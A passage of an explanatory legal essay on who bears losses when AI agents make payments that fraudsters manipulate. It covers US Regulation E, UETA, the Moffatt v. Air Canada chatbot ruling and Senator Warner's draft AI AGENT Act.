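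Arguing that software is not a "person" probably wouldn't help Maya much, even though the commentary's examples are a family member and a co-worker. The company that runs the assistant counts as a person under the rule because it is an organisation. If she runs the program herself, the bank could argue that she made the transfer. The appeals court used similar reasoning about Perplexity's shopping assistant, although under a different law.

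Her better argument is that the fraudster, who had no authority and to whom she had given nothing, initiated the transfer by manipulating the assistant. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the customer's means of access through fraud. But this fraudster only influenced a program that already had her password or token and never obtained either himself, so a bank would have a reasonable basis for refusing to refund her.

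*US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), a news post by the software company Digital Royalty, reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens told customers in November that they were responsible for what an outside agent did in their accounts. Such notices can't remove legal protections, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, on which Regulation E is based, does not let consumers waive their rights by contract. But they do show how those banks are likely to respond to a claim.

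Delegating to an agent makes less difference for Maya than for the British business. If a fraudster had tricked her into sending the $900 herself, Regulation E would generally not have covered the loss either, and the United States has no general equivalent of the UK's reimbursement scheme.

Another US law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), governs whether an agent's deals are binding. Nearly every state has adopted this 1999 model law. It recognises contracts formed by "electronic agents", programs that act without a person's review, even if "no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. If the business's agent had ordered the timber, the owner could not cancel the order just because no human had read it, so the real merchant could still demand payment after the business had paid the fraudster.

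Ordinary law lets the victim of a fraud reject the bargain, so UETA does not make the false invoice a valid debt. It also does not divide the loss between customer and bank. Its rule on mistakes protects individuals who make an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and get no chance to correct it, but not an owner whose own agent made the error.

### When a company's chatbot misleads a customer

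In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the roles were reversed, because a company's software misled a person. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot said that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. According to another page on the airline's website, the discount was not available after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay it.

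Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, said this implied that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

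The decision does not bind other tribunals in the province or courts elsewhere, but its reasoning is persuasive. Air Canada chose to use the chatbot and could correct it, while Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

The principle that a company answers for its own software would favour the bank in the invoice case, since the business chose the agent that sent the order. The comparison is imperfect because Moffatt relied on a false statement by the airline, whereas the bank received a clear order and a fraudster caused the mistake.

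Moffatt's case could be more useful against the agent's maker. If the owner had read on the maker's website, or been told by the agent, that the agent would pay only verified accounts, the owner could argue that this was a careless false statement like the one in that case. The maker's contract might try to exclude such claims. Ashfords warns that an agent's payment can involve an AI company, a wallet provider, a bank and a merchant, each of which may describe itself as a limited technical intermediary. Each one's contract with the owner could then place responsibility for the loss on someone else.

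### The AI AGENT Act

The main US bill on consumers' AI agents would regulate how those agents behave, but would not settle who pays for their mistakes. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill, S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act, on 21 July 2026. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Warner's stated aim is that agents "must be accountable to the people they serve" (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*).

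The U.S. Senate discussion draft that Warner released in June concerns *custodial user agents*, programs that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Their providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The table applies the draft's provisions to the false invoice.

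| Subject | What the draft requires | Effect on the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of the agent | Follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, avoid foreseeable harm, and act with ordinary care | Paying a changed account without checking it could be a breach |
| Records | Keep real-time records of actions and show them to the user on request | The owner could see what the agent did, but the draft does not expressly require it to keep the invoice or the original instruction |
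| Proof of delegation | The FTC sets rules for verifying requests, and NIST identifies or writes standards for limited, revocable credentials | A bank could check a limit such as "existing suppliers only" |
| Access to platforms | Services with more than 50 million US customers must admit registered agents on the same terms as users | Few banks are large enough to qualify |

A platform could still turn away an agent if its provider had not registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitated fraud, or if the user had withdrawn consent. It could also set reasonable security standards, but would have to report any refusals based on them to the FTC. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes this as a separate door for agents. The bill does not address an assistant that works inside the user's own browser and appears to the platform as the user.

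Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill does not divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and agent providers when an agent acts without authority, or settle when an agent can legally bind its user. Breaking the bill's duties would count as breaking an FTC rule, so the agency could seek penalties and, in some cases, money for victims. But the draft gives users no express right to sue, and it holds a provider responsible for a pattern of violations by its agents, so a single $900 payment might not be enough to make the provider liable.

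The draft would also set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". The description of the group's task does not mention consumers. Warner has separately urged the Treasury Department to develop rules for agents in financial services, Biometric Update reported.

Luitel criticized the bill in Fortune because it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. That criticism applies to the invoice as well as to the unwanted shirt. The agent's log and the bank's log could both be accurate and still not show whether the payment fell within the task the owner had set. The bill would also let users have their agent's records deleted, which could destroy evidence they later need.

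Supporters of the bill could reasonably answer that the missing links belong in technical standards, which are easier to update than a statute. The bill directs NIST to cover verifiable delegation and auditable records, and a good standard could give each task an identifier that every company stores. But the duty to keep records falls on the agent, so a bank or shop without a matching duty could ignore the identifier.

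In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), Ellen Goodman of Rutgers Law School doubts that even the agent's own records would be reliable. She argues that today's models cannot reliably explain why they acted, and that when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to the one responsible. Resolving a payment dispute usually requires less information than that. Ashfords recommends keeping the user's instruction, the limits in force, the information the agent relied on and any warnings it received, without trying to expose the model's internal workings. For the false invoice, those records would show the changed bank details and whether the owner had allowed payments to new accounts.

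The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it does not pass the bill before then, a member of the next Congress will have to reintroduce it.
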